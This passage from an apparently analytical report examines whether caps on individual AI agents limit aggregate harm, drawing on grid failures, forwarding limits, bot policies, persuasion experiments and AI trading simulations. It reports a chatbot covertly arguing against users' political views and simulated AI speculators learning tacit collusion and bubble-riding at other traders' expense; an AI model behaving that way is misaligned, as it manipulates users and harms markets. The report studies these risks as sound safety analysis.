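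Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the frequency peaked at only 60.092 Hz and that PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The eastern North American grid is enormous. In Britain's smaller grid, losing 3,800 MW of demand would initially raise the frequency by about 0.9 Hz per second if stored energy were at the 102 gigawatt-seconds that NESO has proposed as a minimum. A footprint that is safe in one grid could therefore be dangerous in another.

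### What the Iberian blackout adds

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power, although the initial generation losses were well within what Europe's reserves could cover. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists three groups of disconnections.

| Time | Generation lost |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW in Badajoz |
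| 12:33:17 | 928 MW across five provinces |

These add up to about 2,000 MW, two-thirds of the 3,000 MW design case. But the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19 and lost its last alternating-current links two seconds later.

The main problem was voltage, which can differ from place to place, whereas frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid. Lightly loaded transmission lines push the voltage up, and power stations can hold it down by absorbing reactive power. When such a station disconnects, the voltage rises further and may cause neighbouring stations to disconnect too. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that grid rules allowed the main Spanish network to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, yet generators could disconnect at 435 or 440.

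Many wind and solar plants could have adjusted to the voltage, but the rules didn't require it. Some conventional plants that should have controlled voltage did so poorly. Engineers had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand and didn't have time. Digital Substation, a trade publication, adds that at least ten disconnections broke requirements and that many rooftop solar systems, which operators couldn't see, also disconnected.

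The last defence was to cut off customers automatically. This works when supply is short, but it also lightens the load on lines, which raises voltage, so it can't stop a cascade driven by high voltage. According to the expert panel, more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the European grid.

An agent that keeps its megawatts within the largest-loss rule could still do serious harm where the local voltage is near its limit. The speed of a change in power also matters. The panel found that some generators changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off.

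### The sizes of blackouts

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues compared blackout records from several countries in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007). They found that the probability of a blackout of size x falls roughly as x to a power between −1.3 and −2. Blackouts above a given size are therefore only about two to ten times as common as blackouts above ten times that size. If harm is proportional to size, the rare large blackouts do at least as much total damage as the common small ones.

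In a simulated grid, demand grows a little each day, some lines fail at random, and overloaded lines may fail in turn. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved. Growing demand uses up the spare capacity and repairs restore it, so the grid settles near the point where each failure causes about one more.

*Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), by Carreras and colleagues, used this model to test ways of preventing blackouts. When simulated operators could stop cascades that involved only a few overloaded lines, there were fewer small blackouts but more large ones. With fewer small blackouts to prompt engineers to strengthen it, the grid ran closer to its limits, much as putting out every small forest fire can leave more fuel for a large one.

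Critics question both the pattern and the explanation. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman tested records of 211 US blackouts in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009) and found a power law plausible for the largest ones, but they could not rule out other distributions. Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed that power laws can also arise when engineers optimise a system against the failures they expect, even if the system is far from a critical point. Many large North American blackouts came from hurricanes and ice storms, so their sizes may partly reflect the sizes of storms. Real companies also strengthen lines in response to forecasts and legal standards, not just blackouts.

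Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar found in 2009 that large North American blackouts had not become less frequent since 1984, despite better technology. Their finding fits the model but doesn't show that preventing small blackouts was the reason.

The model is a reason to keep watching after a cap succeeds. If agents cause no trouble for years, an operator may hold less reserve to save money, and the old cap would then be too high. Britain has already reduced its minimum inertia once, saving more than £200 million. NESO calculates that fast batteries have kept the risk about the same. An operator would need to repeat that check whenever it reduced a margin that a cap relied on.

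### Automated demand that moves together

Software that schedules car chargers and heat pumps often responds to prices. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight, each household saves money by waiting until then, but demand on the grid may jump.

*Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (Mardavij Roozbehani, Munther Dahleh and Sanjoy Mitter, 2012) models a market in which the price reflects recent demand and customers then respond to the price. The market is stable if customers respond less strongly to prices than producers do. Suppose demand is 100 MW too high and the resulting price rise leaves it 80 MW too low. The next errors are 64 MW and 51 MW, and they keep shrinking. If customers respond more strongly, so that the first correction leaves demand 150 MW too low, the next errors are 225 MW and 338 MW. A large trader faces the same instability when its forecasts move the price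 too much.

Sebastian Krause, Stefan Börries and Stefan Bornholdt reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by simulating many separate customers. Small price changes could make these simulated customers buy at the same moment, whereas a model of one average customer predicts that flexible prices smooth out demand. Both studies are theoretical, and real customers may respond less strongly or less uniformly. Bell nevertheless recommends that Britain investigate whether smart tariffs could cause large, sudden changes in demand when prices change, and suggests small random delays as a possible remedy.

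Britain already requires new home car chargers to delay their start, normally by up to ten minutes. If 500,000 chargers of 7 kW started together, they would add 3,500 MW of demand at once. With delays spread evenly over ten minutes, the cars would still get the same amount of electricity, but demand would rise by about 350 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond.

### RAND's model of AI in a grid

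In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) examined what happens as AI spreads among the companies that run a grid. Some companies generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. In each round, one company chooses a new level of production or consumption, usually a profitable one but occasionally a poor one. Companies with AI can choose any level, while the rest consider only levels close to their current one.

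With three AI companies of each kind, the simulated grid quickly reached a good result and mostly stayed there. With six or more, a growing number of runs fell into a much worse state. A company with AI could make a mistake so large that the company that moved next often couldn't offset it. Companies without AI also made mistakes, but small enough for others to correct.

Tapia and colleagues then restricted the AI companies to small changes as well. Total welfare settled at about −970,000. The restriction avoided most of the loss seen in the bad state, where welfare was −4.5 million, but welfare was still far below the roughly −16,000 in runs with few AI companies.

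This is weak evidence for limiting the size of each change. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model that theirs builds on, and they describe the work as exploratory. The result also depends on AI companies sometimes choosing badly from a wide range of options. An agent that rarely chose badly would need the restriction less.

### Current rules for large loads

US regulators are now writing rules for data centres, mainly about how the centres behave during a disturbance. In July 2026, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year (FERC, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The drafts cover subjects such as modelling data, communications and the coordination of protective equipment.

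NERC's rules do not yet specify what drops in voltage or frequency a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting, but NERC expects to add this in 2027. Texas approved such "ride-through" rules in July, according to *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026).

*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) explains that the national standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The 60 connections that left the grid in July 2024 averaged only 25 MW. NERC's draft adds up all the connections at one site, so an owner can't avoid the rules by splitting a site's supply. But several smaller sites with identical backup software could still be exempt from the rules and disconnect together.

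An agent that manages home batteries could control 300,000 of them at 5 kW each. No single battery is large enough to concern a grid operator, but together they can supply 1,500 MW. If the agent switches them all from charging to discharging, the balance between supply and demand shifts by 3,000 MW, more than twice the largest single loss that Britain now covers. A useful cap would count the full swing across all the agent's batteries and limit how many megawatts the agent can shift per minute. It would also need an exception for emergencies like the one in Texas in February 2021, when operators had to cut demand within minutes to save the grid.

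## Rate limits in messaging, publishing and online persuasion

Nobody can predict how far a message will spread the way a grid operator can calculate how far the frequency will move if 3,000 MW disappears. Most posts reach a few people and a handful reach millions, and much of the difference depends on what other people pass on. Online platforms have still tried to limit how much people and software can post, forward and submit.

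### Why reach is hard to predict

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested how much of a song's success comes from people following one another. In two experiments, known as Music Lab, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each experiment, one group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else was divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with zero downloads and developed separately.

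Different songs did well in different worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. Salganik and colleagues measured this unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between pairs of worlds. It was larger than the difference between random halves of the group that saw no download counts, and larger still in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

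The worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so even an agent that knew everything about the songs and visitors couldn't have predicted which song would become most popular in a given world. Salganik and colleagues conclude that such limits on prediction hold "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This is good evidence for P1, although the agent could improve its forecast by watching the early downloads.

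An agent could also fake those downloads. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed people the songs ranked in reverse order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A small amount of fake activity at the right moment can matter more than a large number of honest messages.

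### Limits on forwarding and retweeting

WhatsApp began to restrict forwarding in 2018, after false rumours on the app contributed to mob killings in India. By early 2019, users everywhere could forward a message to at most five chats at once, down from 20. In April 2020, WhatsApp lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. WhatsApp said that the five-chat limit reduced forwarding by 25% and that the one-chat limit reduced the number of highly forwarded messages by 70% within weeks. Outsiders can't check these figures, which measure messages rather than the people who read them. Users can also restart the chain by copying the text into a new message.

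Whether a limit stops a message or only slows it depends on the size of the chats. A message keeps spreading if each person who forwards it prompts more than one other person, on average, to forward it too. The table shows what share of recipients must forward a message to keep it spreading, assuming that everyone who forwards it uses the full limit and no one receives it twice.

| Forwarding limit | Groups of 256 people | Private chats between two people |
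|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | 0.02% | 5% |
| 5 chats | 0.08% | 20% |
| 1 chat | 0.4% | 100% |

In private chats, the one-chat limit stops any message from growing. In large groups, a message still spreads if one recipient in 200 passes it on. WhatsApp has since raised the maximum group size to 1,024, which lowers the last figure in the middle column to 0.1% and removes most of the difference between the two limits.

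In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit on real networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users. The limit slowed a message by a factor of ten to a hundred compared with a limit of 256 chats, but a highly viral message still reached almost everyone.

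That result is partly built into the model. In its basic version nobody loses interest, so a message keeps spreading until every connected user has it. De Freitas Melo and colleagues added a version in which messages expire. With the five-chat limit, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, but when a message lasted about 50, many people had seen it and were not yet persuaded to share it. They suggest using the time before people share a message to find harmful ones and switch off forwarding for them. That time can be short in real chats. When they used the actual gaps between posts in India, 60% of users saw the message within 200 minutes.

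Twitter, now X, tried to slow sharing without a numerical limit. Before the US election of November 2020, it changed the retweet button to open a box inviting users to add a comment. According to the company's *2020 election update* (2020), retweets fell by 23%, retweets with comments (quote tweets) rose by 26%, and total sharing fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets had been only about 6% of all sharing, so for every 100 earlier shares, the change removed about 22 retweets and added fewer than two quote tweets.

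Twitter reversed the change on 16 December. It had hoped for more thoughtful comments, but 45% of the additional quote tweets were single words of agreement and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. The change had also reduced the sharing of both accurate and false posts.

An extra tap deters people because they are in a hurry, but it would do little to restrain an agent, which can fill in the comment box with almost no effort. Limits on agents therefore have to be numerical caps that software enforces.

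### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has had automated editors, called bots, since 2002. On the English edition, anyone who wants to run one must first describe its task to a group of volunteers. They usually allow a short trial, often of a few dozen edits, and check the results before approving the bot. Under the edition's bot policy, an approved bot may make about one edit every ten seconds for routine work and one every five seconds for urgent work. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

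One edit every ten seconds is 8,640 edits a day, or more than 3 million a year. Lsjbot, a bot written by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, was only slightly faster when it produced about 10,000 articles a day for the Swedish, Waray and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia. It had written 2.7 million articles by 2014, and it wrote most of the articles in the Waray and Cebuano editions. A speed limit protects Wikipedia's servers and gives people time to notice a fault, but it can't prevent one bot from writing most of an encyclopedia. The community controls that by deciding whether to approve the bot's task.

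A trial run is a better model for agents than a speed limit. Trials work well on Wikipedia because a bad edit to one article rarely affects another, and because anyone can restore an earlier version. Fifty good edits are therefore decent evidence about the next 50,000. A trial of fifty messages that causes no trouble is much weaker evidence about a large campaign, because the campaign's readers talk to one another.

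Wikipedia's editors ban some uses of AI instead of relying on trials and speed limits. In March 2026 the English edition banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from other editions.

### Small effects on very many people

Chatbots can influence many people without publishing anything, because millions already talk to them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of those groups then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

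| Treatment | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

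For a chatbot with 100 million users, one percentage point would be a million people, more than enough to decide a close election. A chatbot that favoured one side would convert fewer, because it could win over only the people who disagreed with it. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If users were evenly divided, a one-sided chatbot would convert 500,000 people, and ordinary political campaigns and chatbots that favoured the other side would win some of them back.

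The estimate of one point is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Chance alone would typically make two groups of that size differ by about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for their earlier views. The true effect might be close to zero or twice the estimate, and multiplying the estimate by 100 million multiplies the error too.

Simple multiplication is even less reliable for the open conversations. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The open conversation changed 21 minds in 100 among people the researchers had assigned to it. If fewer than about one user in 21 agreed to have one, it would change fewer minds across the whole user base than the covert chatbot. Including the cost of reaching people, Chen and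 colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, although conventional methods were easier to expand. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

Multiplication can also underestimate the total. If each person who changes their mind persuades, on average, half a person more, the total doubles, as with failures in a cascade. A slant in one model affects all its users in the same direction, so it doesn't average out as the mistakes of millions of separate human persuaders might.

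*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. That is good evidence against 20-point shifts in public opinion but poor evidence against a one-point shift, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would not detect because its margin of error is about three points.

One experiment tested something like a rate cap. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even after the experts had practised against them with a coaching tool. But coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. A limit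 on words per minute would therefore remove much of that advantage, although an AI as persuasive as a champion debater could still talk to millions of people at once.

### Floods of submissions

Agents are already using up reviewers' time, which is easier to measure than opinion. Open-source software projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, called pull requests, which the project's maintainers review. Writing a good pull request used to take long enough to limit how many arrived. About a quarter of incoming pull requests may now be low-quality AI output, according to a Linux Foundation survey described in *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of the largest projects rank burnout as their main concern.

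Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that Apache DataFusion, a system for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in less than three hours. On some days the project's automatic tests took more than seven hours to start.

DataFusion now allows most contributors only three open pull requests at a time, and it rejects those from agents without meaningful human oversight. Contributors also run the tests on their own computing allowance, which cut the wait to minutes. GitHub, which hosts the project, has its own tool for limiting pull requests, which Moraes and Wolf (2026) introduced in June in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

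A limit on *open* requests, unlike a monthly quota, adjusts to the reviewers' capacity without anyone having to measure it. A contributor with three places can submit about one request a week if maintainers take three weeks to deal with each, and three a week if they take one. The limit doesn't restrict the number of contributors, however, and the number of accounts submitting to DataFusion for the first time each month more than tripled between June and October. Lamb reports that the backlog is still growing.

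arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, has had the same problem with a different limit. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains. These generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. From 1 October, each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. The site calls this a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

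In the first month under the limit, arXiv received about 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, though the rise might have been steeper without the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteers' spare time now determines how much science appears, even though AI tools let careful researchers get results in days instead of months. The limit does restrict a researcher with three good papers more than one with two bad ones.

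A limit that applied only to AI-written work would avoid some of this unfairness, but reviewers often can't identify such work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as AI slop. Maintainers sometimes flagged a request only because it looked AI-written, so some of these contributors probably hadn't used AI.

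Other projects have instead changed who may contribute. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue and tldraw refuse all pull requests from outsiders and have their own agents write the changes. More AI review could also allow higher limits, but Lamb finds that maintainers increasingly approve changes on an agent's word alone, and that the code gets worse as a result. In *The Contributor Pledge*, Nesbitt (2026) asks contributors to publicly promise to respect maintainers' time. An agent's operator could sign it too, although the people who send hundreds of unread submissions seem least likely to.

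None of these limits protects against a single harmful submission. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era* that the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two serious attacks on open-source software, both spread through accounts that projects already trusted.

### What an agent could count

An agent can easily count the messages it sends. Capping that number works best when each message takes up a person's time, as a pull request does, and the cap should then apply to messages still awaiting an answer. A message cap is a poor limit on influence, because the Music Lab experiment suggests that the agent won't know beforehand which of its posts will spread.

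The number of people reached is closer to what matters, but the agent controls only how many it contacts directly. It can cap that number, counting every member of a group. It can also stop promoting a message once others have passed it on more than a set number of times, much as WhatsApp tightens its limit on messages that have already been forwarded many times.

A cap on the agent's share of a conversation would account for the forum's size. Twenty posts a day would hardly be noticed on a site that gets a million, but they would overwhelm a village group that gets thirty. The cap should be a percentage of last month's posts by other people, so that angry replies don't raise the agent's limit the way rising trading volume raised the selling program's in May 2010. Fake accounts, downloads and likes should have a separate limit of zero, because they distort the figures people use to judge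 what others think.

Private conversations with chatbots are the hardest case for rate limits. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested contacted nobody and spoke about the policy only when users raised it, so a cap on messages sent or people contacted would not have restrained it. The relevant measure is the share of people's conversations about a subject that go through one model, and only the company that runs the model can start to count those conversations.

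## Many agents that each stay small

According to P5, a cap on each agent limits the total footprint of all agents. This is arithmetically true if the number of agents is also fixed. A thousand agents that may each sell 100,000 shares a day can sell at most 100 million a day between them. But that is 25 times the pension fund's order, so the limit offers little protection unless the agents differ enough that they rarely all sell at once.

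### When dividing an action makes it safer

Suppose one agent decides how much to sell each day, and the amount varies with standard deviation σ. Now divide the decision among N agents, so that each agent's sales have a standard deviation of σ/N, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' sales. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

N(σ²/N²) + N(N − 1)(ρσ²/N²) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

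The standard deviation of the total is therefore √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) times what it is when one agent decides everything. The table gives this factor as a percentage.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 44% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 32% | 55% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 32% | 55% |

If the agents are independent, splitting a fixed total footprint among more of them keeps reducing the variation in their combined effect. If their effects have a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 agents to 1,000 barely helps, and the standard deviation stays at about 55% of what one agent with the whole footprint would produce. Lowering the correlation among the 1,000 agents to 0.1 reduces it to 32%. At a correlation of 0.3, the combined effect of 1,000 agents varies about as much as that of three independent agents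 sharing the same footprint.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a firm with one agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover its recoverable losses at the 99% level. With 256 independent agents, the firm needs $153 per agent, but if all 256 share one model, it needs $782 per agent.

The formula describes how far the total strays from its average, and splitting the work among agents doesn't change that average. If the pension fund orders forty copies to sell 100,000 shares each, they will sell 4 million in total.

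A correlation measured on ordinary days can also mislead. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of selling each day, independently of the others, but on one day in a thousand a shared trigger makes them all sell. Over the long run, the correlation between two agents is only about 0.09. There is a 78% chance that a year of trading would not include the trigger, and the agents would then look independent. Germany's solar inverters and the Virginia data centres that disconnected together both had a trigger of this kind.

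### How alike AI agents are

Human traders differ partly because none of them can take in all the available information. Hall (2024), speaking as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in *Monsters in the deep?* that AI traders could lack this variety. Investors would move their money to whichever kind of model performed best, and nobody would have a financial reason to back a different kind. Hall called this a thought experiment and allowed that AI traders might be as diverse as human ones.

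Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how alike language models are by giving seven of them 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Agreement is useful when it pushes a price towards the asset's true value, so they removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared the rest. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging trades across more models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so the average trade of even an unlimited number of such agents would have 69% of one agent's standard deviation.

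More capable models were more alike. Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain these findings are. The least capable models may also have seemed different only because their answers were noisier.

In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that the price followed the asset's true value more closely as similar language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the signal of true value was 25–30% too high. When language models did all the trading apart from a market maker, the price strayed five to seven times as far from true value as it did with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the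 lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow bad advice, but the shared source made them all follow it at once.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how leading models choose between risky options and found two clusters, one of reasoning models and one of conversational models. Mixing the two types might therefore make a group of agents more varied than mixing models from different companies.

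Central banks are now investigating the same question. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is building a simulation called *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules, and researchers will compare how the two divide their money under the same conditions. BIS wants to identify what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the correlation, and which interventions change it. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing, with a report on the agents' behaviour to follow.

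Nobody has comparable data from real markets. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported in April that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee did not think firms were yet using agents in ways that threatened the financial system. The best real evidence about correlated trading comes from older, simpler programs. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling as prices fell, and this selling added to the crash. In August 2007, funds that used similar statistical models held similar shares and sold them together.

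### A model of automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage money for many small investors. The agents form views about 20 shares, adjust their clients' portfolios and check the risk every day. Some sell when prices become too volatile, and others halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Returns come from 33 years of US share prices, but the agents are simple programs, not language models. Kohli made their views as similar to one another as studies have found language models' views to be.

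What Kohli calls the monoculture floor is the limit in the correlation formula. Let H measure how concentrated the market for AI models is, from near 0 for many equal providers to 1 for a single provider. Let c be the correlation between different providers' models and h the share of each agent's view that depends on its client. As the number of agents grows, they come to behave like this many independent investors:

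1/[(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. If h is 0.4 and c is 0.48, the figure from Ross and colleagues, the views of millions of agents are about as varied as those of two independent investors. Replacing the dominant provider with countless equal ones would raise the equivalent number of investors only to 3.5, because the models would still resemble one another.

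The liquidation multiplier describes how selling feeds on itself. It has the same form as the earlier formula for cascades of failures. If news lowers prices by some amount, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times as large, where

κ = πελα/D

Here α is the agents' share of the market, π the fraction of their money under an automatic selling rule, ε how much that rule sells for a given fall in price, λ the effect of sales on prices and D the market's normal trading volume. The formula does not include the number of agents, so dividing the same money among ten times as many agents, each a tenth of the size, leaves κ unchanged. This is a direct problem for P5.

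In the full simulation the multiplier mattered little, because Kohli assumed that price impact follows the square-root law and so grows more slowly than the amount sold. When agents managed 1% of the market, their own trading caused a five-day fall of more than 0.62% in only 1% of periods. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. But the model represents other investors only as a rule for how prices respond. It has no equivalent of the holders whose automatic instructions worry the pension fund, so it may miss the cascades that would make κ important.

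Kohli then tested remedies with agents managing 5% of the market. The last column gives the share of days on which a cap on total trading applied, and the ± figures are 95% intervals.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls | Change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk (percentage points) | Days capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 | – |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 | – |
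| Spread trades over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 | – |
| Vary the settings of the selling rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 | – |
| Cap all agents at 10% of volume once they pass 20% | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 | 14.6% |
| Cap all agents at 5% of volume once they pass 10% | −59% ± 8 | +0.58 ± 1.12 | 54.4% |
| Spread trades, vary settings and use the looser cap | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 | 0.7% |

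The combination worked about as well as the tighter cap alone and almost never had to restrict trading. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, and the combination reduced this to 2.5. The agents did not deepen the slower 2008 crash, because they sold early and bought again before prices reached their lowest point.

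More providers did not help because the agents' views mostly led them to swap one share for another. Agents sold everything at once because of their risk rules, which were the same whichever provider they used. That is an assumption of the simulation, and if language models themselves decided when to cut risk, the number of providers could matter much more. It already matters in the simulation when one provider's model goes wrong. False information lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached only the dominant provider's agents, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

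### Agents that learn to coordinate

Agents can also act together because each finds it profitable. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where several AI speculators know something about an asset's value. They trade with a market maker, with investors who ignore the news, and with others who buy and sell at random. Each speculator uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has paid off in each situation and updates it after every trade. The speculators cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

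The AI speculators learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways this happened. When there was little random trading, the speculators could infer from the price that one of them had traded too much, and the others responded by trading aggressively until cheating was no longer profitable. When there was a lot of random trading, they avoided aggressive strategies because of a few unlucky early losses. At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked and they competed.

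A cap would not prevent this kind of collusion, since the speculators profit by trading *less*. This harms the market because prices reflect their information more slowly and other people find it harder to trade. A cap on well-informed agents could harm the market in the same way.

A second experiment let the speculators plan ahead and added trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the speculators learned to buy together, wait for the trend-followers to push the price above the asset's value, and then sell to them. This is harder than ordinary collusion because each speculator is tempted to sell before the others once a bubble is large, and the others have little way to punish a defector if no large bubble forms. The speculators still converged on the strategy when trend-following was strong. Economists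 knew before AI that rational speculators can amplify trends, and *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents in markets where a formula sets prices.

Each speculator could stay under a modest cap here, because the trend-followers supply much of the buying. Running the speculators on different models might not help either, since each learns the strategy on its own from how prices respond to its trades.

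These results all come from simulation. Goldstein says that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, but argues that the experiments should carry over to real markets because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a market. That is a good reason to expect the speculators to behave the same way in both, but it doesn't show that the other simulated traders are realistic. Real trend-followers who kept losing money might change their strategy or run out of funds.

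### Whether a negligible contribution matters

Suppose 1,000 agents each want to sell 4,000 shares, and automatic selling starts once the total sold reaches 3 million. If they all sell, the total is 4 million and the market crashes. The crash would still have happened if any one of them had not sold.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

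In the market example, 251 agents would have to hold back to keep sales below 3 million. Parfit's principle implies that the agents act wrongly together, but it doesn't determine which of them should hold back, because any 251 would do. The principle is also hard for an agent to apply in advance, when it doesn't know how many others will sell.

Shelly Kagan's answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) relies on uncertainty about which act triggers the harm. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, so one purchase in 25 triggers a new order and the rest have no effect. A customer who doesn't know which purchase is the trigger has a 1/25 chance of causing an order of 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. Similarly, if all 1,000 agents are going to sell and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 4 million shares, each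 agent has a one in 1,000 chance of starting the crash. If a crash would cost other people $100 million, each agent's sale has an expected cost of $100,000.

Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that the expected effect of one purchase may not be close to the average effect. Shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers keep spare stock, so a customer may have good reason to think the chance of triggering an order is far lower than in the simple calculation. Markets and grids also have slack, and an agent may know that today's total is far from the threshold.

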